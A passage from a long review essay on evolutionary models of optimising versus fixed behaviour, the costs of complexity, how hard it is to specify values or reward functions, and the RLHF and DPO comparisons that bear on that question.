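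(*d* − 1) × ε_P > ε_R.

If the penalty were a tenth of the fixed cost, optimising would be cheaper than a list only if the list had more than eleven actions. In the simulations, the fixed cost ε_R was 0.00001 and the penalty ε_P was usually 0.001 or 0.002. With a penalty of 0.001, a list of two actions costs 0.002 and an optimiser costs 0.00101.

Costs alone would settle the matter if foragers couldn't see each other's decision rules. A list could then do no better than the selfish effort in each game, which selfish optimisers would choose anyway. But in this model everyone sees which kind of agent it faces, so a fixed action is also a commitment, and a list can make a different commitment in each game. An optimiser with one concern has to compromise. Let *G* be the extra average payoff that the best list of *d* actions gets against a population of optimisers, compared with what the optimisers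 get from one another. The optimisers can resist the list only if

(*d* − 1) × ε_P > ε_R + *G*.

Suppose half of all meetings have κ = 0.5 and half have κ = −0.5. The stable concern would be 1/3 in the first game and −0.2 in the second, and the stable compromise is about 0.15. Optimisers with this compromise concern average 0.3090. The best list against them is an effort of 0.730 in the first game and 0.438 in the second, which averages 0.3104. The difference, *G*, is 0.0014, so the penalty has to exceed 0.00141.

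The same calculation for other mixes gives:

| Share of meetings with κ = −0.5 | Stable concern | Average payoff of selfish foragers | Average payoff with the stable concern | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.416 | 0.437 | 0.00045 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.302 | 0.309 | 0.00141 |
| 90% | −0.13 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.00044 |

The optimisers need less protection when one game is much more common, because a single concern can then fit most meetings well.

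When the penalty is above ε_R but below the required level, neither a population of selfish optimisers nor one with fixed efforts is stable. When everyone is a selfish optimiser, a forager does best with a fixed list of two efforts, 0.714 and 0.429, because its partners adjust their efforts in response. Once everyone has that list, nobody adjusts, so a selfish optimiser does better and is penalised for only one number instead of two. The population therefore alternates between the two kinds.

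### What the simulations found

DiGiovanni and colleagues tested the model on populations of ten agents over thirty rounds. On average, half the agents started as optimisers with random concerns and half started with fixed, random efforts. In each round, an agent switched to a random strategy with a probability that started at 1% and fell to zero before the end. Otherwise, it picked another agent at random and switched to the strategy that would do best against that agent after costs.

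They note that this process fits learning within an agent's lifetime better than it fits genetic inheritance. They also suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains artificial agents on rewards, might produce similar results, because developers often penalise complex policies and neural networks may already favour simple functions. They didn't test this on trained agents.

The first experiment paired a game that had almost no externality (κ = 0.001) with a second game whose κ ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. The two games were equally common and the penalty was 0.001. Optimisers won in all but one case. They were altruistic when the second game's κ was clearly positive and spiteful when it was clearly negative, and these tendencies were stronger when κ was further from zero. When the second game's κ was between −0.1 and 0.1, the winning optimisers were almost exactly selfish.

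The exception was κ = −0.01, where foragers with a single fixed effort won at every penalty the researchers tried. In these games, a forager loses the square of the difference between its effort and the best effort. The selfish efforts in the two games are 0.4975 and 0.5003, so a fixed effort halfway between them loses only about 0.000002 per meeting. That is less than the fixed cost of optimising, and the penalty makes no difference because it applies once to both kinds of forager. At κ = −0.1, the loss is about 0.0001, and optimisers win.

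Single-action foragers also won when one game was very rare. With the penalty at 0.002, they took over when one game made up 0.005% of meetings, or one in 20,000. Optimisers won at 5%, the next lowest share the researchers tried. For κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5, the crossover should be at roughly one meeting in 7,000, because the average loss from ignoring the rarer game falls to 0.00001 there.

With equal shares of κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5, the winners were altruistic. Foragers put in more effort when they help each other, so there is more to gain from influencing a partner in that game. In mixes of a strong and a weak externality, the strong one largely determined the outcome. When the games had κ = −0.75 and κ = 0.05, the winners became spiteful even if the first game was uncommon, and their spite hardly changed as that game's share rose above about 10% of meetings. A meeting's effect on the stable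 concern is proportional to κ², among other factors, and one meeting in the first game has more effect than a hundred in the second.

The last experiment tracked total payoffs as the penalty rose from 0 to 0.002, with κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5. With no penalty, most populations played the selfish equilibrium, and their total payoffs were close to the lowest in the experiment. At intermediate penalties, populations went back and forth as described above. A penalty of 0.0015 was enough for optimisers to win in all five mixes, and a much smaller penalty was enough in the most unequal mixes, which agrees with the calculation. Total payoffs were then at their highest in most mixes, but they were close to their lowest when κ was negative in 90% of meetings, because the optimisers were spiteful.

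### Complexity costs and the secret handshake

Complexity costs can also protect inefficient behaviour. In the foragers' game with κ = 0.5, the secret handshake let newcomers copy the residents' effort in most meetings and put in an effort of 1 with each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this rule is more complex than a fixed action or ordinary optimising, because newcomers must choose different equilibria with different partners. They therefore give it a higher cost, ε_H.

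A newcomer with this rule gets at most 0.444 minus ε_H against foragers that always put in 2/3, so it can't invade while it is rare. They think the same objection applies to the efficiency result in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, and conjecture that a high enough ε_H would also protect inefficient optimisers across several games.

This protection is limited, because two newcomers that meet get 0.5 each, which is 0.056 more than the residents get. If newcomers make up a share *x* of the population, they do better than the residents once 0.056*x* exceeds ε_H. The threshold is 1.8% of the population when ε_H is 0.001, and about one forager in 2,800 when ε_H is 0.00002. A small group of newcomers could reach such a share by chance, or succeed at a smaller share if its members mostly met one another.

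DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the effort of following a strategy might also rule out some of the strategies that Boyd and Richerson described in 1992. These "moralistic" strategies punish anyone who breaks a rule and anyone who fails to punish, and they can make almost any rule stable, including wasteful ones. But an agent that follows such a strategy has to recognise what counts as a violation in every game. If obeying the rule is only slightly better than being punished, an agent could do better by ignoring the rules and punishments and saving the effort of understanding them.

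### Are the costs realistic?

In each experiment, the researchers set the penalty to about the smallest value at which optimisers almost always won, so the simulations can't show that real animals face costs that favour optimising. The penalty was 100 to 200 times the fixed cost of optimising, which the researchers acknowledge may look unrealistically large.

DiGiovanni and colleagues base their defence on a 1996 paper by Cooper, who distinguished two kinds of cost. Developing a decision procedure has a start-up cost, which he thought a model should treat as a tie-breaker. Learning separate responses and recognising when to use each have recurring costs, which can be substantial. This is a reason to set the penalty higher than the fixed cost, but it doesn't provide an estimate of either. DiGiovanni and colleagues say an ideal measure would come from an accurate model of the energy that different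 kinds of thinking use, but they don't attempt to build one.

The ratio matters less than it seems to because the fixed cost was so small. In the even mix of κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5, raising the fixed cost a hundredfold, to 0.001, would raise the required penalty only from 0.00141 to 0.0024. A forager with one effort for both games would do better than an optimiser only if the fixed cost exceeded about 0.017. The result depends mainly on whether the penalty for storing a second action exceeds about 0.5% of an agent's payoff. If the agent faced twenty games and needed a different action in each, the required penalty could be much lower, because it would apply twenty times to an agent that stored a list of actions.

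A more serious problem is that the model doesn't penalise optimisers for the knowledge they need. To work out its effort, an optimiser has to know κ in every game and α for every partner. If storing κ for a game carried the same penalty as storing an action, an optimiser would be penalised for three numbers in two games, and a list for only two. The list would have the smaller penalty however many games there were. The optimiser might instead observe κ, for instance by watching whether its partner drives fish into its net. A forager with a list also has to recognise which game it is in. But the model includes no penalty for either kind of recognition, or for the meetings needed to learn what a partner wants.

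The model also compares optimisers only with lists of actions. A forager could calculate the selfish effort in any of these games from the formula 1/(2 − κ), without storing separate actions or thinking about its partner. It could also match the list that does best against the altruists in the even mix, by putting in 0.584 + 0.292κ. This rule would need only two numbers even if there were twenty games. Vromen raised a similar objection to Robson's comparison of optimisers with automata. The simulations therefore show that one shared concern can be easier to select than many unrelated actions, but a simple response rule shared across games might be easier still.

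### Reflexes, heuristics and desires

Philosophers of biology have argued about the same trade-off without quantifying it. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, ask how an animal decides whether to help another. The right answer depends on factors such as how closely the two are related, whether the other will return the favour, and whether the group punishes animals that don't help. An animal can rarely calculate all this, so Piccinini and Schulz conclude, citing Gigerenzer and his colleagues, that evolution must select heuristics, shortcuts that are good enough most of the time.

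They treat automatic responses as the default, because these evolved first and are easier for evolution to produce than desires. Bacteria and insects rely on them. Desires have to earn their extra cost, and Piccinini and Schulz describe when each kind should do so:

| Conditions | What selection should favour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rigid response is good enough | An automatic response | Social insects that cooperate with nestmates |
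| Helping reliably pays, but how to help varies | An inborn desire to help | Parents with needy offspring |
| Whether helping pays varies between generations but is stable within a lifetime | A desire to help that the animal learns through rewards | Vampire bats, whose groups can include freeloaders |
| Whether helping pays depends on the occasion, and the animal can tell | Working out its own interest each time | A favour that the other will have to return |

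A heuristic can itself be a preference. For example, a parent with an inborn desire to help its offspring does not need to calculate its reproductive interests, but it still has to work out what the offspring need.

Sterelny's *From fitness to utility* explains how simple rules can approximate optimising. People who repeatedly face important decisions with similar options and stakes have both a reason to develop good heuristics and enough practice to do so. They may then act much like ideal optimisers in familiar settings, even though their minds contain no general optimiser. The same heuristics can fail in laboratory games with strangers, which experimenters design so that the best choice in a single encounter differs from the best choice in repeated dealings. On this view, good results in a stable environment are weak evidence that an agent optimises.

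Sterelny also distinguishes rules acquired by a lineage from those worked out by individuals. Salmon spawn once and die because the journey upriver is so dangerous that saving energy for a second attempt was rarely worthwhile. He suspects they would still do this if their streams became safe. Male cuttlefish follow a two-part rule, guarding a mate if they are large and imitating a female if they are not. Meriam turtle hunters, by contrast, use shop-bought equipment and may hunt for status, a custom that could be too recent for selection to have favoured it directly. If turtle hunting is adaptive, it is because the hunters can adapt within their own lives.

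In his earlier work, Sterelny linked the value of simple responses to the reliability of their cues. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, repeats Sterelny's example of the cockroach, which runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air. Enough of these gusts come from predators to make running worthwhile. Sterelny calls an environment transparent when simple cues reliably indicate what matters, and opaque when they don't, sometimes because other animals produce misleading signals. Candles made the moth's environment less transparent, so its habit of flying towards light became dangerous. In opaque environments, selection may favour animals that combine several cues and can respond in more than one way.

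In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz argues that desires and beliefs evolved because they let animals do mostly the same things as animals with reflexes, but more efficiently. Suppose an ape should accept an offer to join an attractive coalition, and there are ten ways to recognise an offer and ten to recognise an attractive coalition. A purely reflexive ape needs a response for each of the 100 combinations. An ape that first registers "offer" and "attractive coalition" needs only 21 connections, ten to each of these two states and one from the pair to the response. Representing goals saves more, since the animal can compute its responses instead of storing them.

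Schulz accepts that representational decision making is slower and takes more attention than reflexes. He expects it to be worthwhile when the right response depends on many perceptions, when the animal can compute that response easily, and when the environment changes often. When Shannon Spaulding asked whether some decisions are impossible without representation, he agreed that some are hard to make by reflex. An animal that knows that A causes both B and C can immediately see that it should change A to get B. But he thought a reflexive animal could come close by quickly learning which action works.

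In a review of Schulz's book *Efficient Cognition*, Drayson (2018) objects that Schulz compares resource demands of different kinds. In one of his examples, representation reduces sixteen behavioural dispositions to eight. But a reflexive animal doesn't store its dispositions as a list and consult it. Its reflexes use energy, and it isn't clear how to compare that with the effort of drawing inferences. The comparison also depends on the formula. If one system achieves 10 units of performance for 4 of effort, and another achieves 6 for 1, the first is better if we subtract effort from performance, and the second is better if we divide performance by effort. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by subtracting every penalty from fitness, but they still have to assume the sizes of ε_P and ε_R.

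Drayson adds that an animal's body can perform some of the functions that Schulz assigns to representations. A female cricket can find a chirping male without an internal map because the placement of her ears produces signals that steer her towards him. A table of her responses to every combination of sounds would be enormous, but she doesn't have to store one. An animal may therefore need far fewer resources to produce its behaviour than the length of such a table suggests.

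On all these accounts, fixed responses do well when a few situations keep recurring. The accounts differ on what makes an environment varied enough to favour something else. The simulations create variety by including two games, but the games never change. The simulations therefore test Schulz's claim about storage, but not his claim that animals with desires adjust more easily to change.

The foragers' game suggests that adjusting a list could matter more than storing it. Suppose half of all meetings have κ = 0.5, and κ then drops to 0.25 in those meetings. The selfish effort there falls from 0.667 to 0.571. Among selfish optimisers that see the change, a forager whose list still has 0.667 gets 0.3194 in each of those meetings, instead of the 0.3265 it would get with 0.571. It loses about 0.0071 each time, or 0.0035 on average over all its meetings. Until it corrects the entry, it loses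 about two and a half times the penalty that optimisers needed to win in the even mix.

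## How hard is it to specify and find the right utility function?

A forager with an out-of-date list has to correct it entry by entry, whereas a selector that sets a utility function can change many responses with one adjustment. This can make a good utility function easier to find, but it also lets a single mistake affect many responses.

### One taste and eighty-one mornings

Suppose a forager can either fish or pick berries each morning, and the chance of finding each food is one of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Assume all 81 combinations are equally common. Both meals contribute the same amount to its fitness, so it should look for whichever food it is more likely to find. But if it values berries only half as much as fish, it picks berries only when it is more than twice as likely to find them as fish. It therefore makes the wrong choice in 20 of the 81 combinations.

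The table shows what happens if mutations raise its taste for berries in small steps:

| Value of berries (fish = 1) | Mornings with the wrong choice | Average meals per morning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.599 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 0.620 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.633 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.642 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.648 |

Every step brings more food, so a gradual search can find the right taste in four steps. A forager that stored a separate response for each morning and made the same mistakes would need 20 corrections, each adding about 0.0025 meals per morning on average. The first change in taste adds more than eight times as much. Natural selection acts more easily on larger advantages, because chance often eliminates small ones.

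The slope is smooth only because the mornings vary so much. If fish are worth 3, the forager with sixteen mornings behaves the same way whether it values berries at 1.1 or 2.9. Small mutations within that range would not change its behavior, so selection could not favor one value over another.

In the same example, an error in the utility function can do more harm than an error in one stored response. Suppose the forager with 81 mornings starts with the right taste, and a mutation halves the value it places on berries. It makes all 20 mistakes again and loses 7.6% of its meals. If it lost the taste for berries altogether, it would fish every morning and lose 23%. If it had stored responses instead, a mutation that reversed one of them would make it lose at most 1.5%.

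Small errors in taste do little harm because they affect only close decisions. When the forager values berries at 0.8, it makes five mistakes, all on mornings when the two chances differ by just 0.1, and loses about 1% of its meals. When it values them at 0.6, the error doubles and the loss more than quadruples.

An unfamiliar option, such as a sweet but poisonous fruit, can do much more damage. A forager that likes sweetness might eat the fruit every morning, while one with 81 stored responses would ignore it. Changing one value would fix the problem, but the selector would have to do it in time. An owner can quickly correct a manager's incentives, whereas natural selection can do so only if some foragers already dislike the fruit.

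### The right values can differ from fitness

A selector can't always avoid errors by copying its own measure of success into the agent. Galeazzi and Franke compared four types of preference in thousands of random two-player games with two actions per player. The first three are preferences for a player's own payoff, the sum of both players' payoffs, and the difference between them. The fourth is a preference for minimising regret, which is how far the player's payoff falls short of the best they could have got against the other player's action.

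Suppose an agent has no idea what the other player will do, so it takes the action whose worst result is least bad. One action yields 10 or 0, depending on the other player, and the other action always yields 1. An agent that values its own payoff takes the guaranteed 1. An agent that minimises regret takes the risky action, because that could leave it only 1 worse off than the alternative, while the safe action could leave it 9 worse off.

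When all agents chose this cautiously, regret minimisers averaged 6.63 against one another, while agents that valued their own payoff averaged 6.46 against regret minimisers. Galeazzi and Franke proved that regret minimisers are the only evolutionarily stable type of the four under these conditions. If agents maximise expected utility with definite probabilities, the two types behave identically. The best utility function therefore depends on how the agent makes decisions, as well as on what helps it succeed.

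The best values for an agent also depend on the errors in its beliefs, as Samuelson and Swinkels showed. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, tested whether simulated evolution could find values that correct such errors. They started with 40 agents on a 41-by-41 grid. Each agent chose between two actions that had fixed chances of producing offspring. It had an estimate of each chance and a taste for one of the actions, which its offspring inherited with small random changes. Agents whose tastes made up for the errors in their estimates came to dominate every population that survived.

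However, this was an easy search. In one version, the two actions had success rates of 0.20 and 0.15, and the agents estimated them at 0.19 and 0.14. The agents already ranked the better action higher, so any taste for it above −0.05 leads to the right choice. A selector that set behaviour directly would only have to pick one of the two actions.

The order of evolution mattered more. When tastes evolved before predictions, they became positively associated with fitness and remained so after predictions began to evolve. Korb and Brumley suggest that tastes also evolved first in nature, because acting on feelings takes no memory or learning, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence about how thinking first evolved.

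### What can a selector attach a value to?

In these examples, the selector attaches values directly to foods or actions. In practice, it has to connect each value to a signal inside the agent. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of an AI whose designers want it to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree as it learns, but the designers can't tell beforehand which part of its network will represent that concept, so they can't write a utility function that refers to it.

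Turner argues that the same problem applies to the genome and the human brain. The genome can't specify a circuit that makes people afraid whenever they think about death, because people learn the idea of death during their lives, and it probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. The genome can only use signals that arrive at predictable places. For example, it could connect a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and make the detector trigger a reward. Turner concludes that most human values come from simple inborn circuits combined with learning.

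A circuit might be able to find the concept of a person by its location, if that concept ends up in roughly the same part of everyone's brain. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit that relied on the usual location would miss the concept in their brains, so it can't be what makes them care about others.

Some readers of the post thought evolution had solved the problem. One pointed out that animals controlled hunger, fear and mating through signals from the body long before they had a cortex. The newer parts of the brain learn to predict those signals. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear response, so the learned idea is connected to an old value without the genome having to find that idea.

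Another reader suggested that the genome uses a crude detector to train a better one. A newly hatched chick has a circuit that responds to any large moving thing nearby, which is normally a parent. The chick then learns to recognise its own parents and follows only them. This would explain why chicks sometimes follow a human or a glider.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed the body's older control systems, but he asked for evidence that they reach abstract concepts. He rejected imprinting as a counterexample because the senses can directly detect a large moving object. He originally put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at under 4%. He raised it to about 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

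Much of this dispute is about what counts as access. Turner and his critics agree that the genome can use simple signals to influence what an animal learns to value, but disagree about how reliably it can target a particular concept. The imprinting example supports both sides, since the crude detector usually works but fails when the chick's early surroundings are abnormal.

A selector that sets behaviour has the same problem, because it also has to connect each response to a signal. An inborn response to cheating needs a circuit that detects cheating, just as an inborn dislike of cheating does.

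When the selector has access only to simple signals, selecting values is often more useful than selecting responses. A reflex that pulls a limb away from pain produces only that movement, but an animal that dislikes pain can learn to avoid thorns, wasps and fire. However, the selector has less control over what the agent learns to pursue. For example, a taste for sweetness can lead people to eat ripe fruit in a forest but to buy soft drinks in a city.

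After training, a designer can show the network pictures of trees, find the part that responds most strongly, and attach a value to that part. This would be much harder for the genome. The method requires access to the agent after it has learned, and examples that distinguish trees from everything else the network might respond to.

### Inborn behaviour from a short code

The small size of the genome might seem to favour selecting values. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, and each can carry two bits, for a total of about six billion bits. The brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Even if the whole genome did nothing but specify synapses, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 of them. Neuroscientists call this limit the genomic bottleneck.

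Because of the bottleneck, the genome can't list the brain's connections one by one, but it can still encode complex inborn behaviour. Spiders build webs without lessons, and foals can stand within hours of birth. Their genomes must therefore contain compact instructions for growing nervous systems that produce this behaviour. An instruction that applies to every cell of one type can set many connections at once.

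A mutation in such an instruction can also change many responses at once, so this advantage isn't unique to tastes. The forager with 81 mornings could inherit a circuit that compares the chances of getting fish and berries and sends it after the likelier food. Specifying this circuit takes no more information than setting the values of fish and berries. The circuit would be less useful if the animal later had to choose between berries and safety, because it doesn't encode how much a meal is worth.

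### Searching for rewards by computer

Experiments on artificial agents test the search for the right utility function more directly. In reinforcement learning, the reward function takes the place of the utility function, and the agent's policy is its strategy.

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. They simulated a world with two kinds of organism, only one of which could learn. The learners inherited a way of evaluating their situation and used it to adjust their actions. Populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both evolution and learning than with either alone.

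Learning without evolution did worse than the two combined, which suggests that selection had found useful evaluations. Evolution without learning, which is close to selecting behaviour directly, also did worse. But this second comparison is weak, because organisms that can't learn are at a disadvantage however good their inherited behaviour is. Vromen found the same weakness in Robson's comparison.

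The search is also harder than a search for values alone. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that an animal's system for evaluating its actions must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates. A taste for fish doesn't help an animal that can't yet swim or wade, so selection can't improve the taste until the behaviour appears.

In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto treated the choice of reward function as a search for the one that makes learning agents do best, by the designer's measure, over their whole lifetimes. They tried every candidate. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) write in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* that this was so inefficient that the experiments covered only simple rewards, such as a preference for certain objects. If a reward function gives each of six objects one of ten values, there are already a million candidates, and testing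 each one takes at least one lifetime of learning.

Zheng and colleagues used a faster method. They calculated how a small change in the reward function would affect what an agent learned, and how this would affect its later success, then adjusted the reward function to increase that success. Each new agent started with a random policy and learned only from this reward, so only the reward function passed from one lifetime to the next.

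In one task, an agent's lifetime consisted of 50 short episodes, and in each it could visit one of three objects. At the start of each lifetime, object A got a random value between −1 and 1, B one between −0.5 and 0, and C one between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always visited C would average 0.25 per episode. One that tried A and C once each and then kept to the better one would average about 0.385. New agents trained with the learned reward did almost as well as the second strategy. In another task, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. Shortly before each swap, the learned reward began to discourage the agent from visiting the object it had been favouring.

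These reward functions were much more complicated than tastes. Each was a neural network that took the agent's whole history as input, so it could reward visiting A until the agent had tried it, and then reward visiting C. Agents did much worse when the researchers gave the network only the current step. So the search had found something closer to a teaching strategy than a ranking of outcomes.

### Transferring rewards or policies

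Zheng and colleagues also compared their rewards with two methods that pass on a policy. RL² trains a policy with a memory that lasts a whole lifetime, and MAML finds a starting policy that adapts quickly to new tasks.

In familiar conditions, agents that inherited a policy performed well immediately, while agents with the learned reward started from random behaviour. By the end of their lifetimes, the learned-reward agents had overtaken MAML and were performing about as well as RL², though RL² did better overall.

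The researchers then reversed the controls, so that "left" moved a new agent right and "up" moved it down. The inherited policies did poorly, but the learned reward still trained agents successfully. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for agents with a different learning algorithm. The policies couldn't transfer to those agents at all. The reward function was more general because it responded to changes in the agent's situation, such as reaching an object, regardless of which action caused them.

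Later work on robots found a similar advantage. *DrS* (2024) reports that when an environment works differently from before, training a new policy with a learned reward can be more efficient than reusing the old policy. Neither result shows that rewards are better in general. Zheng and colleagues say they did not aim to show this, and that the best place to store knowledge probably depends on the task.

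### Is a reward easier to learn than a policy?

Language models provide a closer comparison, because developers can use the same data to learn a reward or a policy. The data record which of two answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they skip the reward model and adjust the language model's probabilities to fit the preferences.

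RLHF first specifies what a good answer is and then searches for a policy, while DPO selects the policy directly. Both produce a language model that follows a policy, but RLHF's reward model usually stays with the selector and doesn't become part of the language model. Natural selection, by contrast, builds tastes into the animal itself.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why the longer method often works better even though its reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it. They proved that the two methods reach the same result if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and optimisation is perfect.

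The researchers then trained models to summarise online posts. Both methods used the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser. In the two-stage method, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and training used the best and the worst. The language model GPT-4o judged the results, and the two-stage method's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, even when the researchers used only a fraction of the data.

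Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the goal without going through a wall, but a policy needs a direction for every cell. Learning a simple reward first narrows the search to policies that score well on some simple reward. This fits Kalai's theory, in which smaller classes take fewer examples to learn.

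If their explanation is right, the two-stage method's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, so they tested two such tasks. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which makes writing much easier, and the two-stage method gained at most about one percentage point. In the second, the score depended on how many words a summary shared, in order, with a reference summary. A model could judge this accurately only by storing the reference summaries, and it could then copy them out. The two-stage method had no advantage on this task either.

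A policy trained with DPO also works as an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much training has raised the answer's probability. Such models tend to judge answers less accurately than ordinary reward models. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of learning a policy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes this by proving that an implicit reward model can judge answers correctly without being able to produce correct ones. It only has to raise the probability of correct answers by a fixed factor. If that factor is ten, a correct answer that had a one in a billion probability before training still has only a one in a hundred million probability afterward.

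One experiment tested this with a problem that is easy to check but hard to solve: finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward models didn't produce a single correct route, but they recognised correct routes in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for ordinary reward models.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit models' reliance on exact wording. They trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When they reworded the answers, the ordinary models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Training the implicit models had raised the probability of particular words, which could lower the probability of other words with the same meaning. The policies in Zheng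 and colleagues' experiment failed in a similar way when the controls changed, because they had learned particular movements.

This weakens the claim that implicit models judge badly because they also have to write. It doesn't explain why the two-stage method's advantage disappeared in Swamy and colleagues' two special tasks, so the difference in difficulty may still matter. The implicit models also did as well as ordinary ones, or better, when the subject matter changed, for example from general conversation to mathematics, so a separate reward model doesn't always handle new situations better.

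Theoretical work gives further reasons to learn a reward first, but only under certain conditions. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) describes a result by Setlur and colleagues about learning from experts who solve the same problem in different ways. If an agent imitates these experts, its shortfall is at best inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If it learns to judge attempts instead, its shortfall can be inversely proportional to the amount of data itself. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth would therefore require at least a hundred times as much data with imitation, but could require only ten times as much with learning to judge.

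*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when one of the conditions for the two methods' equivalence fails, DPO's objective favours a different policy from the one that is best for RLHF. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that RLHF is less affected than DPO when the assumed model of human preferences is wrong. If γ measures the size of the error, the loss under DPO grows in proportion to γ, while under RLHF it grows at most in proportion to γ². When γ is 0.08, γ² is about 0.006. The claim requires a sufficiently large reward model, and for very small γ other sources of error may matter more.

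### The cost of learning from a reward

Most of these comparisons measure how well the agents perform or how much data they need. They leave out much of the work of turning a reward into actions, which a selector largely avoids if it can supply a finished policy.

Swamy and colleagues explain why using a reward model can take a lot of computation. Calculating a reward function that a given policy maximises takes little work, but finding a policy that maximises a given reward function is much harder because it requires planning ahead. Adding the reward model therefore saves human comparisons but requires more computation, including generating the 25 sample summaries for each post.

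Searching for a reward function takes many times more experience than learning from one, because each candidate is useful only through what agents learn from it. In the task with three objects, Zheng and colleagues updated the reward function 200,000 times, using 64 agents at once. Their settings imply about 256 million steps of experience, equal to about half a million lifetimes of the maximum length, 500 steps. Natural selection would probably need more experience, because it involves no calculation of how a change in the reward will affect learning.

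Each generation of animals also has to repeat the learning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that the animals of one generation may together perform many billions of learning steps, and that what they learned is lost when they die. Only the slight change in which traits are common carries over. A developer can train one agent and copy it, so the amount of learning needed matters much less if many copies do the same job.

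An agent that already knows a lot about its environment needs less data to learn from a reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews experiments in which agents learn predictions, skills or ways of exploring before they receive any reward for the task. One method, VISR, learns a set of policies this way. After brief exposure to a new task's rewards, it infers what the task rewards and combines the policies accordingly. Another method, which uses forward-backward representations, can produce nearly optimal policies for arbitrary rewards from a few examples, within the limits of its approximation.

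A selector could then change the agent's behaviour by changing the reward, with little or no further training. The agent would still have to acquire the general knowledge first, which might not be worthwhile if it had only one task.
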